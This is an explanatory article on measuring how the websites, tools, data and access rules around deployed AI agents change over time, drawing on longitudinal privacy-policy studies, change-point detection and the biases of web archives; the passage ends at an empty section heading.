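# Measuring how the operating environments of deployed AI agents change over time

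## What changes around an agent, and what it takes to measure it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by reading pages, calling tools and taking actions. It relies on websites, software and rules that other people control and keep changing. Suppose a company builds a travel-booking agent that works in March but fails in June, though nobody at the company has changed it. The airline has moved the passenger form behind a new login step. A fare-search tool now requires a parameter named "departure_date" instead of "date". The airline's terms, which did not mention automated visits in the spring, now forbid them.

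That agent is invented, but the travel industry made similar changes in 2026. IATA, the airlines' trade association, set 17 June as the closing date for its hub for application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one program calls another), according to its *Open API Hub Decommissioning Notice*. PhocusWire reported that Amadeus, which supplies booking technology, would disable the keys to its self-service APIs on 17 July. Amadeus marked its public code libraries as archived that day. It kept its enterprise APIs running, so whether customers lost their tools depended on which APIs they used.

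On 11 November, United Airlines added AI agents to the prohibited practices in its contract with passengers. Rijo (2026) reports in *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades* that the rule applies even when a traveller approves each step, and that the airline may cancel such bookings without notice. An agent could fill in every field correctly, receive a confirmation and log the booking as a success, only for United to cancel the ticket later.

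A dependency is something outside an agent that the agent reads, calls or must obey, such as a web page, a tool, a software package or a site's terms. Environmental drift is change in an agent's dependencies over time. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents' reusable procedures, lists detecting drift among the tasks that follow deployment. Measuring drift means knowing which dependencies changed, when, how often, and whether the change mattered.

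### Four layers

The most visible part of an agent's environment is page layout and workflow, meaning where the buttons and fields sit and the order of the steps. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a reworking of a set of test tasks for web agents, describes how sites drop features until a task that an agent could once complete becomes impossible. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reported that 47% of the tasks in an earlier set had become invalid or had outdated reference paths. That figure includes both tasks that nobody can finish any more and tasks where only the recorded route is old, which an agent may still complete by finding its own way.

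Tool interfaces and descriptions form another layer. A model chooses and calls a tool by reading text about it, so a change of wording can matter even when the tool works as before. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) separates three kinds of change: an edited description, a renamed parameter, and the addition of new tools with similar descriptions. The researchers invented the changes for their experiments, then compared them with 11 entries from the public changelogs of Notion and Stripe, dated 2022 to 2026. Six entries matched the edited descriptions or parameters, three resembled the added tools, and two were restructurings too large to fit any category. The categories are therefore realistic, but 11 entries from two companies are not enough to establish how common each kind is, and the researchers do not claim that they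 are.

The data that a page or tool returns, such as prices or statistics, can change even when the page's design or the tool's interface stays the same. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on live sites and found that the reference answers to 13 of 100 tasks no longer agreed with the site, either because the site had updated its data or because the answer used a different definition of the quantity. Data drift therefore invalidated at most 13 of the reference answers.

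The last layer is the rules that govern access. United changed both its passenger contract and its site terms. Southern (2026) reports in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that the updated site terms let search engines index public pages but require written permission for AI agents. An operator who read only the contract would miss the change to the site terms, and one who watched only for broken pages might miss both changes. The layers also overlap. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), United Airlines promises restrictions inside its digital platforms as well, where an agent would encounter the rule on the page.

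A change in any layer can also be a silent change, in which a name or identifier stays the same but what it means or points to changes. For example, a tool called "get_fare" might keep its name but start returning prices without tax.

### Changed environment, changed model, changed tasks

Suppose the travel agent completed 90% of its bookings in March and 70% in June. Environmental drift would explain the drop, but so would two other things.

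The model inside an agent may have changed even if the operator has not touched the agent. Providers update their models, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same. The users may also have changed, for example from asking for return flights in March to asking for four-city tours with a dog in June.

Researchers differ on where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tests models on a grid puzzle in which hazards spread (a changing environment) and the agent's movements become less reliable (a changing agent), but it classifies tool updates as changes to the agent. Under the definition above, tools are dependencies, so their updates count as environmental drift.

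Benchmark tasks also change, because evaluators have to repair tasks that changes on the web have made outdated. The WebVoyager benchmark has 643 tasks on live sites. *RMSWeb* (2026) keeps 588 of them and *Back to Basics* (2026) keeps 536, and both move old travel dates into the future. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that another evaluator loosened a task, changing a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one for at least 4.5 stars. An agent can score higher on the easier task even if it has not improved and no website has changed. *RMSWeb* runs all its models within one time window because scores drift as sites change. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but the scores still apply only to that window.

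Measuring changes in an agent's environment requires observing its dependencies directly, without the agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts traditional drift monitoring, which looks at input data, with monitoring the system's own behaviour, which detects behavioural changes more directly. But detecting a change in behaviour doesn't identify its cause. Repeated runs on the live web have a similar weakness. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues that meaningful changes to sites take a long time to unfold, that the correct answers change in the meantime, and that defences against bots interfere with the test.

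### Why privacy policies are a useful precedent

Researchers who study privacy policies and terms of service have worked on this kind of observation for years. They track text that someone else controls, that can change without notice, and whose earlier versions tend to disappear from the site. An agent's operator faces the same problem. View from the Wing's *United Airlines Quietly Cracks Down On Buying Multiple Tickets To Save Money* reports that United did not tell its customers about one revision of its contract. Identifying what the November 2026 revision changed requires an older copy, such as United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* (2025), revised on 22 January 2025.

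*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) recovered more than a million privacy policies from a web archive and explicitly aimed to include websites that may no longer exist. People can also read and judge a policy, so researchers can check an automatic detector against human readers. But a policy is usually a public page of prose, while a booking form that an agent uses may sit behind a login and look different to each visitor. Methods of sampling and counting should therefore carry over to agents more easily than methods of collecting pages.

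### The measurement chain

Every study of this kind involves seven steps, whether named or not, and each can introduce error: frame, sample, capture, normalise, diff, classify and estimate.

1. Frame. The sampling frame is the list from which the things to be observed are drawn. For the travel agent it could be every page and tool in its logs; Amos and colleagues used lists of popular websites. A frame that omits some kinds of dependency yields an answer about the others only.

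2. Sample. The researcher picks items from the frame and decides how often to look at them. A fixed panel is a sample chosen once and observed again at every later date, with failures recorded and not replaced. A sample goes wrong when it is lopsided, when long gaps between visits merge several changes into one, or when fresh items take the place of dead ones. *An Illusion of Progress?* promises to swap outdated tasks for new ones of similar difficulty, which suits a benchmark for comparing agents and would ruin a measurement of drift, since it deletes the very cases that drifted.

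3. Capture. A capture is a stored copy of a dependency as it was served at one moment. The copy may differ from what the agent would have received, or there may be no copy at all: in *WebFovea* 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. Observation can even cause the trouble. *Back to Basics* spaced out its visits to each site on one benchmark because bot checks rose with the number of requests from one address.

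4. Normalise. Normalisation removes parts of a capture that do not matter, such as menus or timestamps, before comparison. With too little of it, trivia look like changes; with too much, real changes disappear. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of companies' terms, logged an update to American Airlines' conditions of carriage in July 2026 when the airline's page had merely lost a line about enabling JavaScript.

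5. Diff. A diff is a computed list of what was added, removed or altered between two captures. A paragraph that only moved can show up as one deletion and one addition, which inflates the count.

6. Classify. Someone, or some program, decides what kind of change the diff contains and whether it matters, and two careful readers can disagree.

7. Estimate. The researcher turns the classified changes into a share or a rate for the whole frame, and can go wrong by treating an uncertain count as exact or an unfinished observation as finished.

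Changes need careful classification because the size of a diff is a poor guide to its importance. United's ban on agents is a single sentence, and the JavaScript notice was about as short. eBay's terms are harder to classify. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, shows the old and new clauses side by side. The old clause already barred robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without eBay's permission. The version posted in January 2026 adds, in brackets, that this includes buy-for-me agents and bots driven by language models. eBay told its users that it was clarifying a prohibition, while Morton's headline uses the word "bans". A coder who records new prohibitions would probably enter nothing, and one who records new mentions of agents would enter a change. Both rules are defensible, so researchers have to choose one before they start counting.

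An error in capturing a document can also produce a faulty classification. ConductAtlas lists a restriction on automated data collection in Delta's terms, then notes that it inferred the clause from copyright language and common airline practice because the captured document was cut short.

### Precision, recall and confidence intervals

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall is the share of real cases that it finds. If 20 of 200 pages change in a way that matters during one month, and the detector raises 16 alarms, of which 12 are right, its precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. Anyone who has both figures from a hand-checked test can correct a raw count of alarms by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. In this example, 16 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 gives 20, the number of real changes.

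This correction requires precision to be measured on material similar to the material being corrected. The detector raised 4 false alarms over 180 unchanged pages. In a quiet month with only 2 real changes, it would find about one of them and still raise about four false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly one in five even though the detector itself had not changed. Correcting that month's count with the old 75% would give an estimate of seven changes when there were two.

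*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a monitor with 100% precision and 76% recall on known changes, so all of its alarms were real, but it missed about a quarter of the changes. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the job. A maintenance team short of time may accept missed changes in exchange for no false alarms, but a researcher who wants to know how much changed has to correct for the misses.

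A confidence interval shows how far a result could be off because of chance in sampling. If 10 of 50 sampled sites changed their terms, the share is 20%, and the 95% interval by Wilson's standard formula runs from about 11% to 33%. If 100 of 500 did, the share is still 20%, but the interval narrows to about 17% to 24%. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

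The interval is most useful where the count is zero. Fan and colleagues found no false alarms in 599 cases where no alarm was due, and give an interval of 0 to 0.6%. With no false alarms in only 20 cases, the upper end would have been 16%. But the formula assumes that the cases are independent, and these 599 derive from only 49 agent skills, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Websites have the same problem. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) notes that Bank of America warned customers against sharing passwords with agents a week before United acted. If firms respond to the same worries at the same time, a sample of 50 provides less information than 50 unrelated sites would. The interval also doesn't account for a bad sampling frame or a failed capture.

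### Censoring

Something that has not changed when observation ends may still change later, a problem statisticians call censoring. Suppose researchers watch ten pages of terms for twelve months. Four change for the first time, in months 2, 3, 5 and 10, and six do not change at all. The average for the four is 5 months, but reporting that terms last 5 months would be badly wrong because that average leaves out the six pages that lasted longest.

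A better estimate counts all the time that each page spent under observation before its first change. The four contribute 2 + 3 + 5 + 10 = 20 months and the six contribute 6 × 12 = 72, which makes 92 page-months for 4 first changes, or one per 23 months. (This assumes that the chance of a change is the same in every month, which a new law or a wave of imitation would upset.)

The same ten pages give two other figures that are easy to confuse. The cohort change share is the share of items present at the start that have changed at least once by a later date. Here, 4 of the 10 pages had changed after a year, so the share is 40%. The change rate is the number of changes per item per unit of time, including repeat changes to the same item. If the four pages changed seven times in total during the year, the rate across all ten is 0.7 changes per page per year.

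The date of a change is often uncertain as well. Modern Retail (2025) found that eBay had added a line against buy-for-me agents to its robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. The line was in place by December 2025 but absent from an archived copy of 6 October, so eBay added it at some point in those two months. A study that records the date of discovery as the date of the change will place it too late.

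Dependencies are hard to measure once the observer loses access to them. If a site starts to block automated visitors, the observer's captures fail at about the time the rules for agents changed. Treating that site as unchanged up to its last good capture, and ignoring it afterwards, would make the environment look most stable where it had become most restrictive for agents. A fixed panel at least records the failure and its date.

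## One million privacy policies, 1997 to 2019: sampling and detecting updates

Amos and colleagues collected the privacy policies from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages. Their study covers all seven steps of the measurement chain, and at nearly every step a reasonable choice limits the kinds of change the result can show.

### From a list of sites to a pile of documents

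The researchers built their sampling frame from Alexa, Amazon's ranking of websites by traffic. They took two lists a year from 2009 to 2019 and included every site that reached the top 100,000 on any of the 22 lists, which gave 541,616 sites. The frame therefore includes sites that were popular in 2010 but gone by 2015, which the 2019 list alone would have missed. It is weaker for earlier years. The researchers also collected older pages of the same sites, back to the start of the archive in 1996, but this left out sites that were popular in 2002 and gone by 2009.

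The researchers kept the 280,798 English-language sites and divided time into half-years. For each site and half-year, they chose the homepage capture closest to the midpoint, 31 March or 30 September. A program then searched each homepage for a link to the privacy policy. It checked the link text instead of the web address, because sites have to make the text recognisable to visitors but can use any address. To improve the list of search terms, the researchers read 100 pages on which a trial run had found no link.

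When the program found a link, it fetched the policy from the same half-year, removed menus and footers, and saved the remaining text. About 5.2 million homepage captures yielded 1.29 million documents. Most of the other homepages had no policy link that the program could find, and gaps in the archive explain some of the rest.

### Filtering and cleaning

A link marked "privacy" may lead to a cookie notice, a short summary or a page of further links. To remove such pages, the researchers labelled 1,439 documents by hand and trained a random forest, which classifies each document by combining the votes of many decision trees. The trees used the frequency of words and short phrases in the text and of words in the page title.

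The researchers tested the forest on 749 other documents, 651 of them real policies. Its precision was 97.9% and its recall 94.2%, so it kept about 613 real policies, rejected 38, and wrongly accepted 13 of the 98 non-policies. The filter left 1,071,488 documents. If the test figures hold for the whole collection, roughly 22,000 of these are not policies, and the filter rejected about 65,000 real ones.

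A random forest gives each document a score, and documents that reach a chosen threshold count as policies. Amos and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured precision because they expected people to analyse the collection automatically, and a wrong document can do more harm in such an analysis than a missing one. This is certainly true when counting changes. Suppose a site keeps the same policy for three half-years, but in the middle one the program collects the cookie notice instead. If the notice passes the filter, the site appears to have rewritten its policy twice. If the filter rejects a real policy, this only leaves a gap, and the researchers excluded any capture that follows a gap from their count of updates.

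However, such a strict filter can exclude real changes. The researchers defined documents that mix a privacy policy with terms of service as non-policies, so if the filter works as intended, a site that merges the two drops out of the collection when it makes that change.

The researchers also removed some real policies. When a domain expires, a company such as GoDaddy may "park" it by putting up a placeholder page that shows advertising or offers the domain for sale. The placeholder links to the parking company's own policy, and GoDaddy's policy appeared under 7,092 domains in the collection. Without cleaning, each of those domains would seem to have changed its policy when it expired, and every later edit to GoDaddy's policy could have been counted thousands of times. The researchers removed 24,289 captures of parking companies' policies. Where several sites shared one policy address in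 the same half-year, they kept a single copy, which removed another 61,220. They also dropped most policies reached through a homepage that redirected to a different site. This left 910,546 policies from 108,499 sites to analyze.

Whether to remove duplicates depends on what one wants to count. If a company edits a policy that ten of its sites share, a study of how often companies change their rules should count one change, because the company made one decision, but an operator whose agent visits all ten sites has ten affected dependencies. That operator would also want to know about the expired domains, since finding a parking page in place of a site is about as large a change as an agent can encounter.

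### The 95% rule

Amos and colleagues counted an update when two consecutive captures of a policy were at most 95% similar. They took this threshold from *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018), and both teams computed similarity with the same free software. The software builds on Python's *difflib*, which defines similarity as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. The software's page, SeatGeek's *Fuzzy string matching in python*, gives the example of "this is a test" and "this is a test!", which score 97. The texts have 14 matching characters and 29 characters in total, so their similarity is 28/29, or 96.6%, which rounds to 97.

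Suppose a company has a privacy policy of 1,500 words, or about 9,000 characters with spaces, and deletes "do not" from the sentence "We do not sell your personal information". The edit removes seven characters, including a space, so M is 8,993, T is 17,993, and the similarity is 99.96%. The rule records no update, although the policy now means the opposite on the point many readers care about most. The rule would also miss United's one-sentence ban on AI agents in any document of ordinary length.

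To bring the 1,500-word policy down to 95% similarity, the company would have to add about 158 words or delete about 143. Longer policies need larger changes. A policy at the collection's 5th percentile of length (248 words) needs about 26 new words, and one at the 95th percentile (3,404 words) needs almost 360. A new 100-word clause can therefore count as an update in a short policy but not in a long one.

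This also affects the trend, because policies grew longer. The median length rose 74%, from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019 (the paper rounds this up to a doubling). A policy of median length needed 92 added words to trigger the rule in early 2009 and 160 in late 2019. If companies had made edits of the same size throughout the decade, the rule would have found fewer of them towards the end.

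The rule also misses gradual change because it compares each capture only with the one before. A company that altered 3% of its text every half-year would have a very different policy after ten years but no recorded update. Comparing each capture with the first one as well would catch this.

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, used a finer measure, the Jaccard index. They split each policy into sentences and divided the number of sentences that two versions share by the number of distinct sentences across both. If the 1,500-word policy has 60 sentences and one of them changes, the versions share 59 of 61 distinct sentences, which gives 0.97. Any value below 1 means that some sentence differs, so the index detects the reversed clause. It ignores order, so moving a paragraph does not affect it. But correcting a typo or changing the "last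 updated" date also lowers the index, so somebody has to sort the trivial changes from the important ones.

### Finding the moment when vocabulary shifts

The 95% rule works on one site at a time. Amos and colleagues also looked for change across the whole collection by computing the share of policies that contained particular words and phrases in each half-year. This gave a short series for each word or phrase, which they searched for change points, dates when the typical level shifts.

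The researchers used PELT, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). It divides a series into stretches of similar values, adding a fixed penalty for each cut. If a phrase appears in 1, 1, 2, 1, 9, 10 and 10 per cent of policies over seven half-years, PELT with a suitable penalty would make one cut, between the fourth and fifth.

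1. Measure the misfit with no cut. The average is about 4.9, and the squared distances from it add up to about 123.
2. Try a cut after the fourth half-year. The stretches now average 1.25 and 9.7, and the squared distances add up to only 1.4.
3. Add the penalty. If each cut costs 10, the total is 11.4, far below 123, so the cut stays.
4. Try further cuts. Even a perfect fit could save only another 1.4, which is less than the 10 that a cut costs, so the search ends with one change point.

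The method allows several measures of misfit, including squared distance. The penalty sets how sensitive the search is. With a penalty of 0.1, the method would also cut between the 9 and the first 10, and with a penalty of 200 it would find no change points. The total number of change points therefore means little by itself, and the useful finding is where they cluster.

Trying every possible set of cuts would take too long on a long series. PELT works from left to right and stores the best division of everything up to each date, so for a new date it only has to try positions for the last cut. It also discards any position that can't be the best one later, whatever numbers follow. Killick and colleagues prove that this pruning doesn't change the answer. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) mentions uses of the method on DNA sequences and oceanographic data.

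In the privacy policies, the change points cluster around the arrival of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. This pattern describes the collection as a whole and doesn't identify which sites changed. The collection doesn't follow a fixed set of sites, so a phrase can also become more common because different sites are present. Half of the sites have six captures (about three years' worth) or fewer.

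### Did the GDPR cause the spike?

The share of policies with an update also jumped in the first half of 2018, for both popular and obscure sites. To test whether the GDPR was responsible, Amos and colleagues picked 20 phrases connected with it that had been rare in early 2015. Policies that contained at least one of these phrases in early 2018 had gained an average of 136 lines, net of deletions, since the previous capture, compared with 15 for the others.

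Among the policies with GDPR phrases, the median gain was 20 lines and a quarter had no net gain, so a minority of very long rewrites pulls the average up. Among the others, at least three quarters had no net gain. Part of this contrast arises because a long policy is more likely to contain any given phrase and has more text to revise. Still, a company can mention the GDPR in a line or two, and these policies typically grew by much more. The check is also evidence that the spike didn't come from the archive having fewer captures for that half-year, since missing captures would not make policies with GDPR phrases grow faster than the rest.

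Two teams had already studied the GDPR with captures closer together. Degeling and colleagues took the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 EU countries, 6,759 in all, and scanned them every month from January to October 2018, with three scans in May. They covered 24 languages and manually checked the sites where their program found no policy. Half of the sites that had a policy changed it in the month before 25 May. Linden and colleagues used English-language policies from the Wayback Machine, with at most one capture a month. They compared one version from before the law with one from after it for 3,084 policies from sites popular in the EU and 3,592 from a worldwide set. More than 45% of the policies changed between March and July 2018.

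The two similar figures measure different things. Degeling and colleagues could detect a single altered sentence, while Linden and colleagues counted a change only when similarity was 95% or less, so the first team would report more change even on the same sites. Linden and colleagues also dated each policy's main change to the month of significant change closest to the GDPR's start, so a site that rewrote its policy every month would be dated right beside the deadline. This definition biases their chart of dates towards May 2018, and the chart can't show how much change a normal spring would bring. The half-yearly series from Amos and colleagues can, because it measures every interval the same way.

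A law with a known effective date helps identify why policies changed, because the date comes from outside the data. The median policy's growth from 876 to 1,522 words over ten years could have had many causes, such as new advertising partners, more cautious lawyers, successive laws, or a different mix of sites in the archive, and the trend alone can't distinguish them. Most of these causes act slowly and affect sites at different times, so they couldn't explain thousands of unrelated sites rewriting their policies within a few weeks of a date that legislators fixed two years earlier.

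Degeling and colleagues found both gradual growth and a sudden jump in the length of privacy policies. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018, or about 37 words a month. It then grew by more than 500 words in under three months, reaching 3,603 by late May. The GDPR may well have caused some of the earlier growth too, since it passed in 2016 and companies had two years to prepare, but only the final jump coincided with the law taking effect.

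The inference fails if the method of measurement changes at the same time. Degeling and colleagues used archived copies for 2016 and 2017 and their own captures afterwards. They found a significant change between November and December 2017, when one source replaced the other, and attributed it to the switch. They also found that a country's list of the top 500 sites in May shared, on average, only 387 entries with its January list. Comparing the two lists would have mixed changes in policies with changes in which sites were listed, so they followed the January sites throughout as a fixed panel.

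A comparison group makes the inference stronger if the law does not affect that group. Linden and colleagues found that policies grew by 35% in the EU set and 25% in the worldwide set. The ten-point difference does not isolate the GDPR's effect, because the law also binds companies elsewhere that serve people in the EU and probably caused some of the 25% growth. Switzerland offers a somewhat cleaner case. Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2026), in *Overcoming Language Barriers*, collected policies from more than 35,000 Swiss- and EU-facing sites before and after September 2023, when Switzerland revised its law and the EU made no matching reform. Swiss policies mentioned people's data rights more often afterwards, including rights that the GDPR requires a policy to mention and Swiss law does not. At least 18% of the local Swiss sites used automatic policy generators, so some of those changes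 may reflect the decisions of a few template writers rather than independent decisions by each site.

The absence of a jump is much weaker evidence than its presence. California's privacy act became enforceable on 1 July 2020, but *A Bilingual Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Policies* (Hosseini, Utz and colleagues, 2024) found that websites widely adopted its requirements only with a later amendment, which took effect in January 2023. Until then, they used more than 60 variants of a link whose wording the act prescribed. A researcher who looked for that wording in the summer of 2020 might have concluded that the law had no effect, when sites were complying late or in their own words. Even a well-timed policy rewrite is not evidence that a site tracks its visitors any less.

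### What half-yearly captures lose

Two captures a year can show at most two changes a year. Suppose a policy changes at random moments, four times a year on average, and every change is large enough to detect. About 86% of half-years will contain at least one change, so the record will show 1.7 updates a year instead of 4. For a policy that changes once every two years on average, the record will show 0.44 updates a year instead of 0.5. Half-yearly captures therefore suit documents that change slowly, but they would badly undercount monthly changes, and the error would be largest for the fastest-changing dependencies. The cohort change share is less affected because it only requires detecting that something changed at least once.

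The captures can miss a change that is reversed before the next one is taken. If a site bans automated visitors in April and lifts the ban in August, the captures from 31 March and 30 September are identical. An agent could have failed on that site all summer because of the ban, and the record would show no change in its environment.

Capture dates also vary within each half-year because the archive often has no capture near the midpoint. Two neighbouring captures may be days apart (late June and early July) or nearly a year apart (early January and late December), and a longer gap leaves more time for an update. Even the GDPR spike is hard to date. The target date for the first half of 2018 was 31 March, eight weeks before the law took effect, yet Degeling and colleagues saw half of the policies change in the last month before the deadline. Either many of the captures were made after the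 target date, or many sites in the larger collection updated their policies early. The half-yearly count can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require checking the date of each capture or collecting captures more often.

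## What web archives miss and distort

Researchers who study the web's past can only use saved pages, and archives hold some sites, dates and page parts more fully than others. The resulting error is called archival bias. Amos and colleagues recorded where their program lost material from the Wayback Machine, and only about a quarter of the 5,223,228 homepage captures led to a candidate policy.

| Outcome | Homepage captures | Share |
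|---|---|---|
| Program downloaded a candidate policy | 1,292,420 | 24.7% |
| No policy link found on the homepage | 2,336,849 | 44.7% |
| Homepage appeared blank | 383,337 | 7.3% |
| Homepage not in English | 310,563 | 5.9% |
| Policy not archived in that half-year | 271,736 | 5.2% |
| Homepage redirected to a capture from another half-year | 158,727 | 3.0% |
| Other causes | 469,596 | 9.0% |

The researchers checked 100 random failures of each common kind to see how many were caused by the program itself. Four of the 100 homepages where the program detected no link did have one, as did three of the 100 "blank" pages. At those rates, the program's errors lost about 2% of all captures (4% of 44.7% plus 3% of 7.3%). This estimate rests on only seven pages, so it is uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 in 100 runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, but even the upper end would explain only a small part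 of the loss.

Most of the missing policies are therefore not due to errors in the program, and many are not due to gaps in the archive either, since a homepage without a policy link may belong to a site without a policy. The fifth row shows the clearest archive failure. For roughly every five policies the program downloaded, it found a link to one more that the archive had not saved in that half-year.

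The losses were larger among lower-ranked and unranked sites. After cleaning, the program had a policy for 37.2% of homepage captures from the 1,000 most popular sites, 23.9% from sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, and 9.6% from unranked sites. The unranked group accounts for more than half of homepage captures. It combines obscure sites with every capture made before 2009, when the rankings begin, so its low rate reflects the age of the captures as well as the obscurity of the sites.

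The number of policies also dips in late 2009 and early 2018. Homepage captures dip in the same half-years, so the cause is in the archive. The GDPR took effect in early 2018. A site with no capture from that half-year is left out of the update count then and again at its next capture, which has no capture from the previous half-year to be compared with, so its GDPR rewrite is never counted. If the archive lost sites at random, the share of policies with an update would stay about the same, but losing mostly obscure sites, which update less often, would raise the share even without a new law. The spike appears at every level of popularity, which is good evidence against that explanation. The dip may, however, help explain how a count centred on 31 March included rewrites made in May, because with few captures near that date, the program would have used later ones.

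### How captures go wrong

Archives visit some pages far more often than others. *Archiving the Relaxed Consistency Web* (Xie, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2013) reports that the Wayback Machine captured Yahoo's homepage 512 times in March 2013. A popular site can look less stable than an obscure one merely because the archive captures more of its short-lived changes. Some pages have no captures. In Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), 18% of a sample of web addresses still worked but were missing from the Wayback Machine, which held 72% of the sample. The check used only server status codes, so an address counted as working could still lead to the wrong content.

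Site owners can also exclude their sites from an archive, for example with a robots.txt file. Amos and colleagues give this as one reason some policies are missing.

If an archive has no capture of a page from the date a program requests, it may return one from another date. A program that ignores the difference could file one copy under two half-years and record no change between them. Amos and colleagues rejected such redirections. In *You Call This Archaeology?*, Hantke, Calzavara and colleagues (2023) asked a range of archives for the homepages of 5,000 popular sites as of 15 July 2022. The Library of Congress returned copies for 2,496 of them, none captured within six weeks of that date.

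Even a correctly dated archived page may contain parts from other dates, because an archive may save a page's main file and its images, style sheets and scripts on different days. The Wayback Machine labels the assembled page with the date of the main file. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages*, show a university department's homepage labelled 14 May 2005. Of its 26 embedded files, one is missing and the others were saved between nine days and 2.1 years later. Their earlier report, *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014), found a few pages whose parts were saved more than ten years apart.

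To measure how common this is, the team took 4,000 web addresses, found 2,756 of them in archives, and examined one capture a month, 82,425 in all. They compared the date the archive saved each embedded file with the date the site had last modified it, which servers often send with the file. Suppose the archive saved a page on 10 May and its image on 20 May. If the site last modified the image on 1 May, the page had the same image on 10 May, so the combination is genuine. If the site modified the image on 15 May, the page never appeared with that version of the image on 10 May. Without a modification date, it usually remains unclear whether the combination is genuine.

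At least 5% of pages combined files that could not have appeared together. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), the team's paper on the experiment, reports that at most 17.9% of pages were both complete and consistent in time. Such mismatches matter little for privacy policies, whose text is usually in the main file. They matter much more for a booking form that scripts assemble in the browser, because an old main file combined with a newer script could produce a layout that no agent ever encountered.

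Finally, a site may serve different content to different visitors. Most of the Wayback Machine's captures come from the United States, but Amos and colleagues could not determine where a particular capture was made. An archive's crawler can normally access only public content, and a site may treat it differently because it is a crawler. A site can also serve two visitors different pages unintentionally. Xie and colleagues opened two accounts on the Chinese microblogging service Weibo, followed the same 340 users from both, and loaded the two feeds side by side. Once, a message posted 16 minutes earlier appeared in only one feed because Weibo's servers had not yet synchronized.

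### Archived pages compared with live ones

Hantke and colleagues tested how consistently the Wayback Machine records security headers, the instructions a site sends with a page to tell the browser what protections to apply. For 5,000 popular sites between 2016 and 2022, they compared groups of captures made within five days of each chosen date, which should nearly always agree. Among the groups in which a header appeared at least once, captures disagreed in 10.1% of cases for a header that controls whether other sites may embed the page, and in 17.9% for a more complex header. On most of the affected sites, the header was missing from some captures. A study that used one capture per date could therefore show a site dropping and restoring a protection when the site had changed nothing.

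The researchers also compared the archive with the live web. On 14 April 2023 they visited 20,000 popular sites and looked for archived copies from within a day of that date. For the visits from the United States, 6,412 sites could be compared on at least one header, and 512 of them (8.0%) differed. They traced the differences as follows:

- In 283 cases, the live visit and the archived one had ended at different addresses after redirection.
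- In 17 cases, the archived copy was too old.
- 93 sites sent the headers to an ordinary browser but withheld them from a visitor that identified itself as the archive's crawler.
- In 38 cases, the two visitors received different pages, often because one got an error message.
- The remaining 81 cases, or 1.26% of the 6,412 sites, had no explanation.

This is a close match, and the differences were only slightly more common for visits from Germany (8.7%) and Australia (8.5%). But the comparison covers only popular sites and a few lines of technical instructions. One company can also greatly distort a result. For one recent header, 69% of the sites that used it differed, mostly because Google's many domains did not send it to the crawler.

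The way a researcher reads an archived page can reverse a trend in page content. Hantke and colleagues counted trackers (outside services that follow visitors across sites) on 2,026 sites. When they read only the saved HTML, the average fell from 1.95 trackers per site in 2016 to 1.71 in 2022. When they loaded the same archived pages in a browser and let the scripts run, the average rose from 6.80 to 7.23. Saved HTML misses trackers that scripts add after the page opens, and it would miss a form field added the same way.

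### Falling coverage since 2025

The Wayback Machine's captures of 100 news homepages fell by 87% between May and October 2025, according to *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* (Deck and Tameez, 2025). Gizmodo quotes their counts as 1.2 million captures from 1 January to 15 May and 148,628 from 17 May to 1 October. The archive's director attributed the fall to "a breakdown in some specific archiving projects in May". The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* reports gaps for government websites too.

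The counts average about 89 captures per site per day before the break and 11 after it. Eleven a day would be enough for a half-yearly study if every site got that many, but some sites had days with none. The A.V. Club notes that the archive has no copy of Oregon Public Broadcasting's homepage from the day President Trump ordered the National Guard to Portland.

A count of daily changes that runs across May 2025 would probably make news sites appear to become more stable, because the archive captured fewer of their edits. Documents that change less often are less affected, though still at risk. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the Wayback Machine to collect AI companies' policies up to August 2025. A policy often states its effective date, which helps establish when a captured version began to apply,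 but versions that nobody captured are missing from the record. It is unknown whether the breakdown affected those companies' pages.

Publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will scrape it for training data. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, cites a count of 23 major news sites that do so, and Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) adds hundreds of local ones in the United States. This is worse for research on agents than a technical breakdown, because the site owners who worry most about AI are probably also the most likely to restrict agents.

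### A trend produced by coverage alone

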